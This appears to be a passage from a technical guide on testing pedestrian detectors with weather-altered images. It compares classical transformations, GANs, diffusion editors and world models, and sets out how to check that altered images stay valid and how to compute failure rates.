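The missing cars are a predictable result of matching distributions. Suppose that 30% of a developer's clear photographs contain a pedestrian but only 10% of the rainy ones do, because fewer people walk in the rain. A generator that keeps every pedestrian produces rainy pictures of which 30% contain one. For a picture with a pedestrian, and all else equal, the best discriminator returns

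$$D^*=\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.30}=0.25,$$

so it treats the pedestrian as a sign that the picture is generated. The generator can match the rainy photographs perfectly only if it removes two of every three pedestrians. If the percentages were the other way round, it would have to add pedestrians to empty streets.

If the GAN deletes or adds a pedestrian, the image's label becomes wrong. The test then counts a miss when the detector correctly finds no one where a pedestrian was deleted, and a false positive when it correctly finds an added one. Suppose the detector would miss the pedestrian in 10% of real rainy pictures, and the GAN deletes the pedestrian in 5% of the generated ones at random. The measured miss rate is then $0.05+0.95\times0.10=14.5\%$. The GAN can also bias this rate downward by making the remaining pedestrians clearer than they would be in real rain.

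A developer can make the network less likely to delete objects by choosing clear and rainy photographs with similar contents, for example from the same streets at the same hours. The two sets need to be balanced for lorries, bicycles and everything else in the picture, as well as for pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues list missing trees and cars among the threats to their results. They had no objective measure of image quality and printed examples for readers to judge.

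Small objects are particularly likely to disappear when images are translated. Attaoui and colleagues found that distant cars vanished when they translated simulator scenes with pix2pixHD, which they attribute to the lack of such tiny cars in its training data. They consider these cars irrelevant to driving, but a person 50 m away, who is about 41 pixels tall in the image, is certainly relevant to the pedestrian detector. The developer would therefore have to check separately at what size people begin to disappear.

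The cycle loss is supposed to prevent deletions, but a generator can satisfy it without keeping the object visible, because the loss only requires that the second generator can reconstruct the original. The first generator can store the necessary information as a faint pattern in the pixels, which the second learns to decode. A picture of 320 by 240 pixels contains 230,400 colour values, and a change of one level in 255 to each, which nobody would notice, can store 28,800 bytes. The position of a pedestrian takes up only a few bytes. Training can produce such a code without anyone intending it, because the code lowers both the adversarial loss, since the picture matches the pedestrian-free rainy streets, and the cycle loss, since the second generator can restore the pedestrian.

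A low cycle loss is therefore weak evidence that the labels are still correct. A developer can check for hidden information by adding slight noise to the rainy picture before translating it back. If a pedestrian who was invisible in the rain no longer reappears, the reconstruction probably depended on a faint pattern hidden in the picture. Such a pattern, which has no equivalent in real rain, could also affect the system under test directly.

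### Rare weather, severity and weather that nobody photographed

A GAN can leave out whole kinds of weather, a failure known as mode dropping. Suppose that 1% of the rainy photographs show heavy spray behind a lorry, and that the generator reproduces everything else perfectly but never makes spray. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated images is then about 0.0035, out of a maximum of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The omission therefore adds only 0.5% of the maximum penalty, a difference that random fluctuations in training can easily hide. Common kinds of rain affect the loss much more, although the rare kind may be more important for a safety test.

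Severity is hard to control too. UNIT has no setting for the amount of rain. MUNIT's style vector can be varied, but its numbers have no units, and Li and colleagues note that one vector may mix light, cloud and rain in ways that are hard to interpret. If TACTIC finds a style that causes many errors, the developer can't tell whether it corresponds to 5 or 50 mm of rain an hour, whether it lies within the ODD, or how often it occurs. The developer could estimate the rainfall from the generated image, but would need real photographs with measured rainfall to calibrate the estimate.

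A GAN learns weather from its training photographs, so using it to translate thousands of images adds more streets to a test but no more variety in the weather. DeepRoad's heavy snow came from 1,000 frames of one 29-minute YouTube video, and its hard rain from 1,000 frames of another. According to the titles cited in an earlier version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, the first video shows a drive through snow in Greenville at 7 a.m. on 4 January 2018, and the second is an hour of rain on a car roof. The test therefore covers only snow like that of one morning. Its rain images also lack the moving wipers that would normally be on, because the team removed frames that showed them.

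A GAN trained from scratch cannot help a developer who has no pictures of dense fog at night. A developer with a thousand unlabelled pictures can train a GAN on them and take the labels from the base images, which saves annotation. To also check the GAN's output against real fog, the developer has to keep some of the pictures out of training, preferably whole recordings, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

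### Where GANs are still useful

Once trained, a GAN translates an image in a single pass through the generator. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, usually run their network many times for each image. This difference in computation matters when a search needs thousands of images, as in TACTIC and DESIGNATE, or when a tester wants to convert long recordings.

GANs trained on pairs are also better at keeping labels correct. Attaoui and Pastore prefer pix2pixHD to CycleGAN where a label map exists, but only because a picture made directly from the map is more likely to agree with it. Retraining on Mars images gave nearly the same accuracy on real photographs with either GAN, with medians of 0.50 for pix2pixHD and 0.51 for CycleGAN when mirroring guided the search.

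Diffusion models have taken over much of the work when developers lack suitable weather photographs, because many are pretrained on very large and varied sets of images. In 2025, Attaoui and Pastore expected them to replace costly simulators as a source of test scenes as well. But they saw labeling as an obstacle here too. A diffusion model can generate a convincing landscape, but they considered it infeasible to get a matching segmentation map from the same model.

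## Changing images with diffusion models and image editors

Diffusion models learn from captioned pictures, so they can draw a condition that a developer has described but never recorded, such as dense fog at night. They can also redraw everything else in the picture, including the pedestrians, so the main difficulty in testing with them is limiting what changes.

### Making an image by removing noise

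Training starts from a real picture $x_0$, with its pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The program draws random noise $\epsilon$ from a normal distribution and mixes it into the picture:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so the last steps are almost pure noise. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption $c$, and estimates the noise. Training reduces its average squared error,

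$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2.$$

The program can turn an estimate of the noise into an estimate of the picture by solving the mixing formula for $x_0$. This multiplies any error in the noise estimate by $\sqrt{(1-a_t)/a_t}$. The factor is 1 at $a_t=0.5$ but about 10 at $a_t=0.01$, so a single step from almost pure noise gives a useless picture. The program instead removes a little of the noise, runs the network on the result and repeats both steps, typically a few dozen times. The rough layout appears in the early steps, before the details.

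To strengthen the effect of the caption, most programs use classifier-free guidance. As *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains, the network learns to work both with and without the caption. During generation, the program runs it both ways and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+w\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)].$$

A larger weight $w$ makes "heavy rain" more obvious, but no value of $w$ corresponds to 50 mm an hour.

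Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, works on a compressed version of the image in which each cell represents 8 by 8 pixels. In the invented pedestrian detector's images, a person 50 m away is 41 pixels tall, or about five cells. Compressing and decompressing the image can alter a person this small even if the model changes nothing else.

### Instruction editing, inpainting and control maps

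The simplest way to alter a real picture, called SDEdit, is to add some noise to it and then remove the noise with a caption such as "a street in heavy rain". A little noise leaves both the street and the weather unchanged, but enough noise to change the weather may also erase a pedestrian. *SceneCrafter* (2025), which presents an editor for driving scenes, notes that SDEdit struggles to keep fine geometry.

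Instruction editing changes a base image according to a command, such as "make it foggy". InstructPix2Pix, an early model of this kind, learned from pairs of images showing a scene before and after an edit. According to *SceneCrafter*, the language model GPT-3 helped write the commands, and an image generator produced the pairs. The fog that InstructPix2Pix adds is therefore modelled on generated fog, not on photographs of the same street in different weather. InstructPix2Pix has one guidance weight for the base image and another for the command, but neither guarantees that a particular pixel will stay unchanged.

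With inpainting, the developer marks an area to keep, and the model fills in the rest to suit the caption. If the marked area includes the pedestrians, their labels stay correct, but the added weather doesn't change their pixels. In the earlier fog calculation, the pixel value of a dark coat rises from 60 to 169 in dense fog at 50 m. Inpainting leaves it at 60, so the detector receives a clear-weather pedestrian in front of a foggy street, who is probably easier to detect than a pedestrian in real fog. Inpainting is therefore suitable for changing the background, for example from a town to a forest, but not for adding fog, darkness or rain. The new background may also contain unlabelled people.

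ControlNet, an addition to Stable Diffusion, guides the generation with a map of edges, depth or segmentation calculated from the base image. Anything missing from the map can change. For instance, a person's dark coat may leave no edges against a dark wall, and a model guided by an edge map may then leave the person out.

| Method | What stays fixed | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | nothing exactly | any pixel, including road and people |
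| Inpainting | the pixels in the protected area | everything outside it |
| Edge map | roughly, the contours in the map | colour, texture, light, objects with weak contours |
| Depth map | roughly, the distance of each surface | colour, road markings, the text on signs |
| Segmentation map | roughly, the outline and category of each object | clothing, lighting, the direction a person faces |

### The 2024 driving study

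*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu et al., 2024) compares three strategies for testing lane-keeping software. The first edits images by instruction, using InstructPix2Pix. The second uses Stable Diffusion to inpaint everything except the road. The third, inpainting with refinement, adds noise to the inpainted image and then removes the noise under the control of an edge map, so that the original road and the new surroundings fit together better. The base images were frames from the Udacity driving simulator, which supplied the exact outline of the road. A developer working with photographs would have to annotate or estimate that outline.

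A lane-keeping system steers continuously, so the test needs a moving scene. Diffusion models are too slow for this, and they may draw the same hillside differently in successive frames. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a CycleGAN for each strategy and condition, using 2,000 pairs of frames, to imitate the diffusion model. The driving systems received the CycleGAN's images, while the simulator continued to calculate the car's movement.

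They sorted conditions by their distance from the systems' training data and chose three near ones (sunny, summer, afternoon), three intermediate ones (autumn, desert, winter) and three far ones (dust storm, forest, night). Combining four driving systems, three strategies and nine conditions gave 108 runs, in which the cars left the lane or hit something 600 times.

| | Instruction editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement |
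|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion time per picture | 0.9 s | 1.2 s | 2.2 s |
| Pictures rejected by the semantic check | about 48% | under 1% | 12% |
| Failures in near conditions | 35 | 12 | 22 |
| Failures in intermediate conditions | 124 | 24 | 20 |
| Failures in far conditions | 252 | 61 | 50 |
| All failures | 411 | 97 | 92 |

Baresi and colleagues describe the 600 failures as 20 times the number found under the simulator's own conditions, which produced 31. They don't state how many runs produced those 31, so the ratio doesn't compare failure rates. Instruction editing accounts for 411 of the 600 failures, and human raters found its pictures the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that these pictures may have misled the driving systems. The 411 failures are therefore worth investigating, but they don't show how often the systems would fail in a real dust storm.

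The semantic check uses a segmentation network to mark the road in the original and the altered picture, and rejects the altered one if the two roads match too poorly. To assess the check, people compared 108 pairs of pictures and reached a clear verdict on 87. The check had accepted 51 of these, including 3 that people judged invalid, and rejected 36, including 16 that people judged valid. The published error of 3% is the number of wrong acceptances as a share of all 87 pairs. Only accepted pictures reach the test, and people judged 6% of those invalid. Wrong rejections can also make a test too easy if the segmentation network fails to find the road in the same difficult pictures that would confuse a driving system.

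A run of one driving system took 15.7 minutes without augmentation, 53 to 77 minutes with a diffusion model in the loop, and 16.0 minutes with a CycleGAN. The 2% increase for the CycleGAN excludes preparation, including more than 150 GPU hours to train the networks. The whole evaluation took more than 1,000 GPU hours.

In a smaller trial, Baresi and colleagues tested InterFuser, which drives through a simulated city using cameras and a laser scanner. It committed no infractions in the original scenes, but ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles in the altered ones. For this trial, the inpainting also protected people, vehicles, signs and traffic lights, and the check covered them too. But the check compares the areas each category occupies, so it could accept a red light that had faded or changed colour. This may have caused some of the 25 red-light infractions. The trial also kept the clear-air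 laser data, whereas a real dust storm would affect both sensors.

### Rain, snow and the correct driving action

Baresi and colleagues left out rain and snow because they reduce grip, so the correct driving action may change even though the road has the same shape. With a friction coefficient of 0.7 on dry asphalt and 0.2 on snow, a car braking from 50 km/h stops in 14 m on asphalt and 49 m on snow. A braking point copied from the dry recording would be much too late on snow. They did keep "winter", which a diffusion model may well draw with snow. The pedestrian detector doesn't have this problem, because the correct box around a person doesn't depend on grip.

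Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *The Constant Eye*, using FLUX, a newer image model, to redraw 2,304 real driving scenes in ten styles, including heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk and a toy-like computer graphic. The recorded path remained the reference in every style. Generating the 69,120 pictures took about 960 GPU hours, or 50 seconds each. The scores of three standard planners, which calculate a path from camera images, fell by 5.8% to 10.1% on styles that were not in their training data.

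Those scores include progress along the route, so a planner that slows down in heavy snow loses points even though slowing down may be the right decision. The average also mixes weather with styles that no camera would produce, so it is unsuitable for estimating a failure rate.

Wang and colleagues rely on FLUX to preserve the layout of the scene and describe the geometric changes as negligible. Another of their results indirectly supports this, since the same planners' scores fell by at most 1.0% when they were given DINOv3, a pretrained image network with fixed weights. If FLUX had often bent the road or moved the cars, these planners should have failed too. Missing pedestrians at the edge of the scene could still go unnoticed, because they rarely affect the path.

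### ChatGPT and newer image editors

Jöckel and Seifert tested whether a general-purpose chatbot could replace the traffic-sign transformations that the Fraunhofer team had programmed by hand. They gave ChatGPT 4o pictures of signs, mostly under 100 by 100 pixels, and asked for one effect at a time.

| Effect | Result |
|---|---|
| Rain, haze | acceptable |
| Darkness, backlight | the same brightness change for sign and background |
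| Motion blur | general blur without a direction |
| Dirt or steam on the lens, dirt on the sign | no visible effect |
| Darkness, dirt and steam together | a badly rotated triangular mask and a grey gradient as background |

The uniform darkening does not account for the reflective coating of real signs. ChatGPT did better when asked for light, medium and heavy rain in different winds, varying the amount of rain and the direction of the drops. Jöckel and Seifert judged a few examples by eye and did not run a sign-recognition model on them. ChatGPT 4o also dates from 2024, so the trial is weak evidence about current editors. The trial's results are more useful as a list of effects to check in any editor.

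*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test with a newer open editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. It used the editor to change something that should not matter, then checked whether the system under test still met a written requirement. For example, one driving network must not accelerate when a vehicle is within 10 m ahead in the same lane. The network broke this rule in 39.7% of the images in which the editor had turned that vehicle green, and in 11.3% of those in which the editor had turned it blue.

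According to separate recognition models, an average of 93.4% of the edited pictures still showed what the requirement needs, such as the vehicle ahead. The lowest figure was 71.4%, for edits to the density of trees in scenes with a green traffic light. After looking at examples, Mozumder and colleagues concluded that the recognition models had undercounted, partly because the light was hard to see even in some of the original pictures. On average, 16.3% of the tests exposed a failure. If the recognition models were right and every picture that no longer showed what the requirement needs caused a failure, those pictures would account for about two-fifths of the failures.

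The team made the base images for the road and rover tests with image generators it had adapted to each requirement. Only the Mars tests started from real photographs. In those tests, the big rocks that the network had to find remained in 99.7% of the edited pictures, and adding a dust storm caused failures in 2.4%.

### World models that respond to the car

All these methods alter images without changing what happens next. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can mislead. Further training raised a planner's score on recorded scenes from 0.698 to 0.809. But when the planner's decisions determined where the car went, the same training lowered its success rate from 82.2% to 78.1% and raised its collision rate from 4.4% to 12.2%, because small errors in speed accumulated.

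They measured those rates inside a world model, a generative model that predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's actions. A test can start from a real recording, but the model generates everything after that, so this is simulation rather than augmentation. The measured rates are only as reliable as the model's predictions.

Developers are beginning to compare such tests with road trials. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that six versions of the company's driving software ranked the same in its world model as in real vehicles, for both hazardous lane changes and late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because the two scales run in opposite directions. With only six versions, the 95% confidence interval for the stronger correlation runs from about −0.24 to −0.99. The world model could rank the versions correctly even if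 it halved every failure rate, so the ranking helps developers choose a version but not estimate how often it fails. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a similar system for reproducing known failures, but reports only qualitative improvements on the road.

Independent results are less favourable. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) tested two open world models on 400 driving clips, each paired with a commanded manoeuvre. A separate model then estimated which manoeuvre each generated video showed.

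| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Correct manoeuvre (chance is 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before the average error exceeds 1.8 m, half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos looked slightly more realistic but followed the commands less often. Even with a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car at 50 km/h takes about 2 seconds to brake to a halt, so Vista's predictions leave the permitted error band before the car has stopped in an emergency. Oefinger and colleagues attribute the general problem to the training data. World models learn from recordings of people driving, who rarely do the strange things that a faulty system might do, so the predictions are least reliable for the failures testers are looking for. They argue that a world model's results should count as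 safety evidence only after they have been quantitatively compared with real outcomes, within a declared range of conditions.

Two reviews support parts of this. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that a world model can look plausible but miss rare interactions or the effects of the car's own actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for rare events to be reported separately. Neither Vista nor Epona is Xiaomi's model, so these results don't refute Xiaomi's claim, but they show that realistic video is not evidence for it.

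### Choosing between classical, GAN and diffusion methods

| | Classical transformations | GANs | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of severity | physical units for some effects, such as visibility in metres | none, or a style vector without units | words and guidance weights without units |
| Realism | good for blur, noise and uniform fog; poor for snow and wet streets | can be good for weather like that in the training pictures | can be good for many kinds of scene, but varies with the method |
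| Label safety | high, with known exceptions such as rotated boxes | low for unpaired training, better with label maps | high for protected pixels, otherwise uncertain |
| Traceability | a formula and its settings explain each pixel | the developer can store the network and its training pictures | the developer can store model, prompt, settings and random seed, but rarely knows the training data |
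| Cost | programming effort, then usually little computing | training for each condition, then about 12 ms for a small picture | no new training, but about 1 to 50 s per picture |
| Real data needed to make images | measurements for the settings, sometimes depth maps | often a thousand or more pictures of the condition | no pictures of the condition |

Traceability means that someone else can find out how an image was made and reproduce it. An online editor is a poor choice for traceability because its provider can replace the model at any time, and the same prompt for fog may then produce a different image.

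For the pedestrian detector, the developer would do best to compute fog, noise and blur with formulas, because the ODD can define their limits in measurable units. A diffusion model is better suited to snow and wet streets, as long as the aim is to find failures and someone inspects the images on which the detector fails. Jöckel and Seifert tried to combine the two approaches by computing simple shadows and snow and having ChatGPT make them look real, but they did not get the results they had hoped for. Even if an editor succeeded, it could thin or thicken computed fog, so the developer would have to measure the visibility again in the finished image.

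## Checking that a changed image is still a valid test

When the pedestrian detector misses someone in an altered image, the developer can count the miss as a failure only if the image could occur in the operational design domain (ODD) and its label is still correct. Formulas for fog or noise leave every pedestrian in place, so the main doubt is whether the pedestrian is still visible. GANs and diffusion models can also remove or add pedestrians. To check the altered images, the developer can start with rules that take almost no effort to run and finish with human review.

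### Three faults in altered images

Changing an image can make an object invisible, as when dense fog removes so much of a pedestrian's contrast that the pixels contain no trace of the person.

An edit can make the label wrong even when the image looks perfect, for example by painting over a labeled pedestrian or adding an unlabeled one. The developer can then correct the label and keep the image.

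Sometimes a changed image shows an impossible scene, such as a pedestrian's legs showing through a snowdrift. The developer has to discard these images, along with images of possible scenes that lie outside the operational design domain (ODD).

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured how often the first two faults occur. They call an image valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task's domain. For an animal classifier, an image of a strangely coloured dog is valid, however unrealistic, but an image of a car is not. They ran five programs that search for images a classifier gets wrong. Each program produced 100 images of handwritten digits and 100 of house numbers, all meant to show a 5, and 20 photographs meant to show a pizza. Two of 220 crowd workers judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella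 dropped the images they disagreed on. In the table, the first figure is the share of images that were valid, and the second is the share of valid images that still showed the 5 or pizza.

| Program | Method | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | strong pixel changes | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | faint pixel changes | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
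| Sinvad | generative model | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | generative model | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | redrawn outlines | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not run |

Most of Sinvad's house-number images were legible, but only 9% of the legible ones still showed a 5. Many of the classifier's supposed errors may therefore have been correct readings. These programs search for images that fool a classifier, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary weather changes.

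*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with newer generators and 364 human assessments. On the more complex tasks, diffusion models produced up to 80% more valid images with the right label than simpler generative models did.

### Limiting severity by rule

The developer can avoid making many images with invisible pedestrians by setting a limit on severity in advance. For fog, the limit can apply to each pedestrian separately. In the earlier dense-fog example, a dark coat 100 m away differs from the wall behind it by only 3 pixel levels. A rule could leave a pedestrian out of the miss count when this difference is below a set minimum. Other rules keep the images relevant. In the Mars tests by Attaoui and Pastore, for instance, the search avoided views that were at least 70% sky.

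Many transformations have no physical unit to limit. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, derive limits from human vision instead. They measure an alteration by its visual change,

$$\Delta_v=1-\mathrm{VIF},$$

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives. They set $\Delta_v$ to 0 if the change is imperceptible or improves the picture. This lets them compare settings whose effect depends on the picture, since the same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark photograph and wash one out in a bright photograph.

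To find the limits, Hu and colleagues showed pictures to about 2,000 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether there was a car. For each of eight transformations, five people judged each of 1,000 altered pictures. The researchers sorted the pictures by $\Delta_v$ and looked for the value at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals. For ImageNet pictures, this limit was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random colour changes. (For brightness, the paper gives 0.80 in one place and 0.87 in another.) For the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, the frost limit was 0.61, so a developer can't reuse the limits for a different kind of picture.

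For alterations up to the limit, a model has to be at least as accurate on altered pictures as on the originals. It should also keep its answers up to a second limit, which testers can check without labels. None of 13 models met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this may be partly because of the test itself. With added noise, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, and the standard deviation of this difference was 0.61 percentage points. With a standard deviation that large, the model could pass only if it were a full percentage point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which would require accuracy above 100%.

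*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to 14 transformations, 16 categories and 7,718 people. No model matched people over the whole range from the original picture to complete distortion. People coped about equally well with different types of noise, so a developer may not need a separate human experiment for each type.

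VIF applies only to changes in pixel values, not to rotation or other geometric changes. Another measure is unlikely to work for geometric changes, because *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) found none that matches human tolerance of them. Limits for rotation should therefore come from measured camera angles. A whole-image measure is also a poor guide for small objects. A pedestrian 41 pixels tall and 16 wide covers about 0.03% of a two-megapixel image, so $\Delta_v$ would hardly change if that person vanished. Hu and colleagues tested only whether a picture contains a car and left object detection to later work.

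### Pedestrians whom nobody could see

A serious objection to using human vision as the limit for a safety test is that it can mean deleting images of some of the most dangerous moments. If the ODD includes dense fog, the car will meet pedestrians whom no person could see in the camera image, and it must not hit them.

But a miss in such an image still isn't a detector error. The developer should keep the image and change the expected answer. The vehicle should recognise that it can't see far enough, then slow down, rely on another sensor or stop. Suppose the camera can show a pedestrian only within 20 m. With a reaction time of 1 second and a friction coefficient of 0.7, the car can't exceed about 40 km/h and still stop within that distance. A test of the whole vehicle can check whether it responds correctly, while a test of the detector alone can at most check whether the detector reports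 poor visibility.

The objection doesn't refute Hu and colleagues' requirement, which applies only within the limit and doesn't imply that every failure beyond it is acceptable. But it does mean that the limit shouldn't be used to decide which images to discard. The limit may also be too lenient as a safety target, since human drivers sometimes hit people they failed to see in time. Viewers given more than 200 milliseconds may also recognise more.

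### Comparing segmentation before and after

The developer can find deleted or displaced objects by running a segmentation network on the base image and the altered one and comparing the results. Baresi and colleagues did this for the road and required a similarity of at least 0.9. They chose that threshold using 150 images of straight roads and bends.

For pedestrians, the program should compare each labelled person separately. Suppose a picture contains three nearby adults of 10,000 pixels each and a distant child of 650 pixels. If the editor deletes only the child, the combined areas covered by people before and after the edit still have an IoU of 0.98, so the image passes a threshold of 0.9. The program should also look for people in the altered image who have no label.

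If a pedestrian is missing from the second segmentation, either the editor deleted the pedestrian or the network failed to detect one who is still there. The program can't distinguish these cases, so it should send the image to a human reviewer. Fog computed by formula leaves the pedestrian in place, so a mismatch is more likely to come from poor visibility or a network error than from a wrong label.

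### Automatic filters and the images they discard

An out-of-distribution detector flags images unlike those it was trained on. The two that Riccio and Tonella tested, DAIV and SelfOracle, use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. SelfOracle sets its threshold from the share of ordinary training images it may wrongly reject. To set its own threshold, DAIV also needs a set of deliberately unsuitable images, such as celebrity faces.

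Riccio and Tonella report that these validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average. Adding up their counts over all programs and tasks gives a less favourable picture:

| | DAIV | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected among 95 images that people judged invalid | 40 | 29 |
| Rejected among 819 images that people judged valid | 216 | 107 |
| Agreement with people over all 914 images | 70% | 81% |

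A validator that accepted every image would have matched people's judgments 90% of the time. Most of the validators' correct rejections were of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, but they rejected almost all of those, including 46 that people could read. Among the other images, SelfOracle rejected none of the 65 invalid ones and DAIV rejected 10.

Riccio and Tonella attribute this to the low-level features that an autoencoder learns. The training digits all had black backgrounds, so a little grey noise could be enough for an autoencoder to reject an image. ImageNet is so varied that autoencoders trained on it could reconstruct almost anything, including incoherent patchworks that people rejected.

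Both validators are trained on the same data as the system under test, which makes the filtering circular. If that data contains hardly any fog, the detector may perform badly in fog, and the filter may reject foggy images as unfamiliar. That would leave the images the detector was best prepared for. The segmentation check has the same weakness if its network was trained on images of the same streets.

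Consider a hypothetical set of 1,000 foggy images, all valid. The detector fails on 2% of the 700 easy images and 40% of the 300 hard ones, or 13.4% overall. A filter rejects 5% of the easy images and 60% of the hard ones, regardless of whether the detector fails on them. The detector fails on about 61 of the remaining 785 images, or 7.8%. All 215 rejected images were valid, but removing them lowered the measured failure rate by more than 40%.

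A vision-language model can answer written questions about a picture, so the developer might ask it whether the labelled person is still visible and whether anything in the scene is impossible. It is trained on different data from the detector and can explain in words why it rejected an image. But it may miss the same small, dark figures as the detector. The commercial models in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* also rejected a few real bad-weather photographs. If those photographs were the hardest, a filter based on such models would still make the test too easy.

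The developer can check any filter by running it on the real reference set and comparing how often it rejects easy and hard images. If it rejects real photographs of dense fog, the developer shouldn't use it to delete synthetic ones. It is safer to use filters only to choose images for people to inspect.

### Review by people

People are a more independent check because people and networks find different images difficult. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), the best of 52 networks matched people's errors only about half as closely as people matched one another's.

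*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) shows that a check can find many invalid images. SmartInside AI, a company that looks for defects in power lines, wanted to know whether its software would work in Canadian weather. It used InstructPix2Pix to add rain, fog and snow, each at three strengths, to 847 Korean photographs, producing 7,623 images. Two trained reviewers looked for missing parts, invented objects and heavy distortion. Company experts then checked every image that both had accepted, because a layperson may not notice that the editing has made a cracked insulator look whole. Only 54.2% of the 6,493 images in the final set were valid.

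The study had excluded the other 1,130 images, mainly because the reviewers disagreed about them. Excluding disputed images is convenient for a study of validators, but in a safety test it removes borderline cases, which may include the hardest valid ones. A third reviewer should decide these cases, or the developer should report the result with and without them. The company's criteria also excluded a white-out in which even experts couldn't find a defect. White-outs happen in Canada, so the software should be able to report when it can't inspect anything.

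To save labour, Ghobari and colleagues built HiL-TV, which calculates 13 measures of similarity between each altered image and its original. A simple classifier uses these measures to classify the alteration as valid or invalid. When the classifier's confidence is too low, a person labels some of the remaining images and HiL-TV retrains the classifier on those labels. The reported accuracy covers the whole set, including the images that people labelled, which count as correct. The last column gives the accuracy without those images.

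| Images | Share judged by people | Accuracy over the whole set | Errors among images judged automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | 19.5% | 96% | 5.0% |
| Power lines | 43.0% | 99% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 96% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 99% | 5.6% |

With the same number of human labels, HiL-TV was more accurate than a single threshold on either VIF or an autoencoder's reconstruction error. For the power lines, reconstruction error had almost no correlation with validity (0.02), compared with 0.70 for VIF. Ghobari and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder needed adjusting to these images. In HiL-TV, people label only the images on which the classifier has low confidence, so they never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. A developer should also have people check a random sample of the high-confidence decisions.

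Reviewers shouldn't know whether the detector passed or failed, because that could influence their judgement. They should first look at the altered image alone to decide whether a pedestrian is visible, because the base image would show them where to look. They then need both images to check the label.

### Rejections and the failure rate

For every rejected image, the developer should record the base image, the transformation and its settings, the check it failed, the fault found and the detector's output. If reviewers reject 5% of the light-snow images but 60% of the heavy-snow ones, the test will contain far fewer heavy-snow images than planned. The developer then has to generate more of them or report that the generator can't produce them reliably.

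In a hypothetical test, the pedestrian detector fails on 60 of 1,000 altered images. Reviewers examine these 60 and find 25 invalid, because nobody can see the pedestrian in 15 of them and the other 10 show an impossible scene. That leaves 35 valid failures. The failure rate also depends on how many of the other 940 images are valid.

| Assumption about the 940 passes | Valid images | Failure rate |
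|---|---|---|
| all valid | 975 | 3.6% |
| 20% invalid | 787 | 4.4% |
| invalid as often as the failures (42%) | 583 | 6.0% |

Reviewing only the failures can lower the measured failure rate but never raise it. A developer who stops there would report an improvement from 6.0% to 3.6%, even though the true rate on valid images might still be 6.0%.

The reviewers therefore examine 200 randomly chosen passes and find 40 invalid, or 20%. Allowing for sampling error, probably between 15% and 26% of all passes are invalid, which gives a failure rate between 4.2% and 4.8%.

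Some passes may also turn out to be failures. Suppose that in two of the 160 valid passes in the sample, the image editor added a pedestrian who is not in the labels, and the detector missed that pedestrian. With corrected labels, both are failures. Scaling up to all 940 passes adds about nine failures and raises the failure rate from 4.4% to 5.6%. Two cases are too few for a precise figure, and the true number of hidden failures could plausibly be between 2 and 34. The reviewers would have to examine more of the passes to narrow that range.

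## Measuring how close augmented images are to real ones

Images with computed fog can each pass every individual check and still be easier for the pedestrian detector than images of real fog, perhaps because the computed fog is slightly too smooth or always the same shade of grey. Developers look for such differences by comparing the augmented images as a group with a real reference set. The usual scores for this comparison rely on a general-purpose image network, while newer ones rely on how the system under test responds to the images.

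### FID

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, before classifying it. Similar pictures usually have similar features. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses 2,048 features from Inception-v3, a classifier trained on about a million ImageNet photographs.

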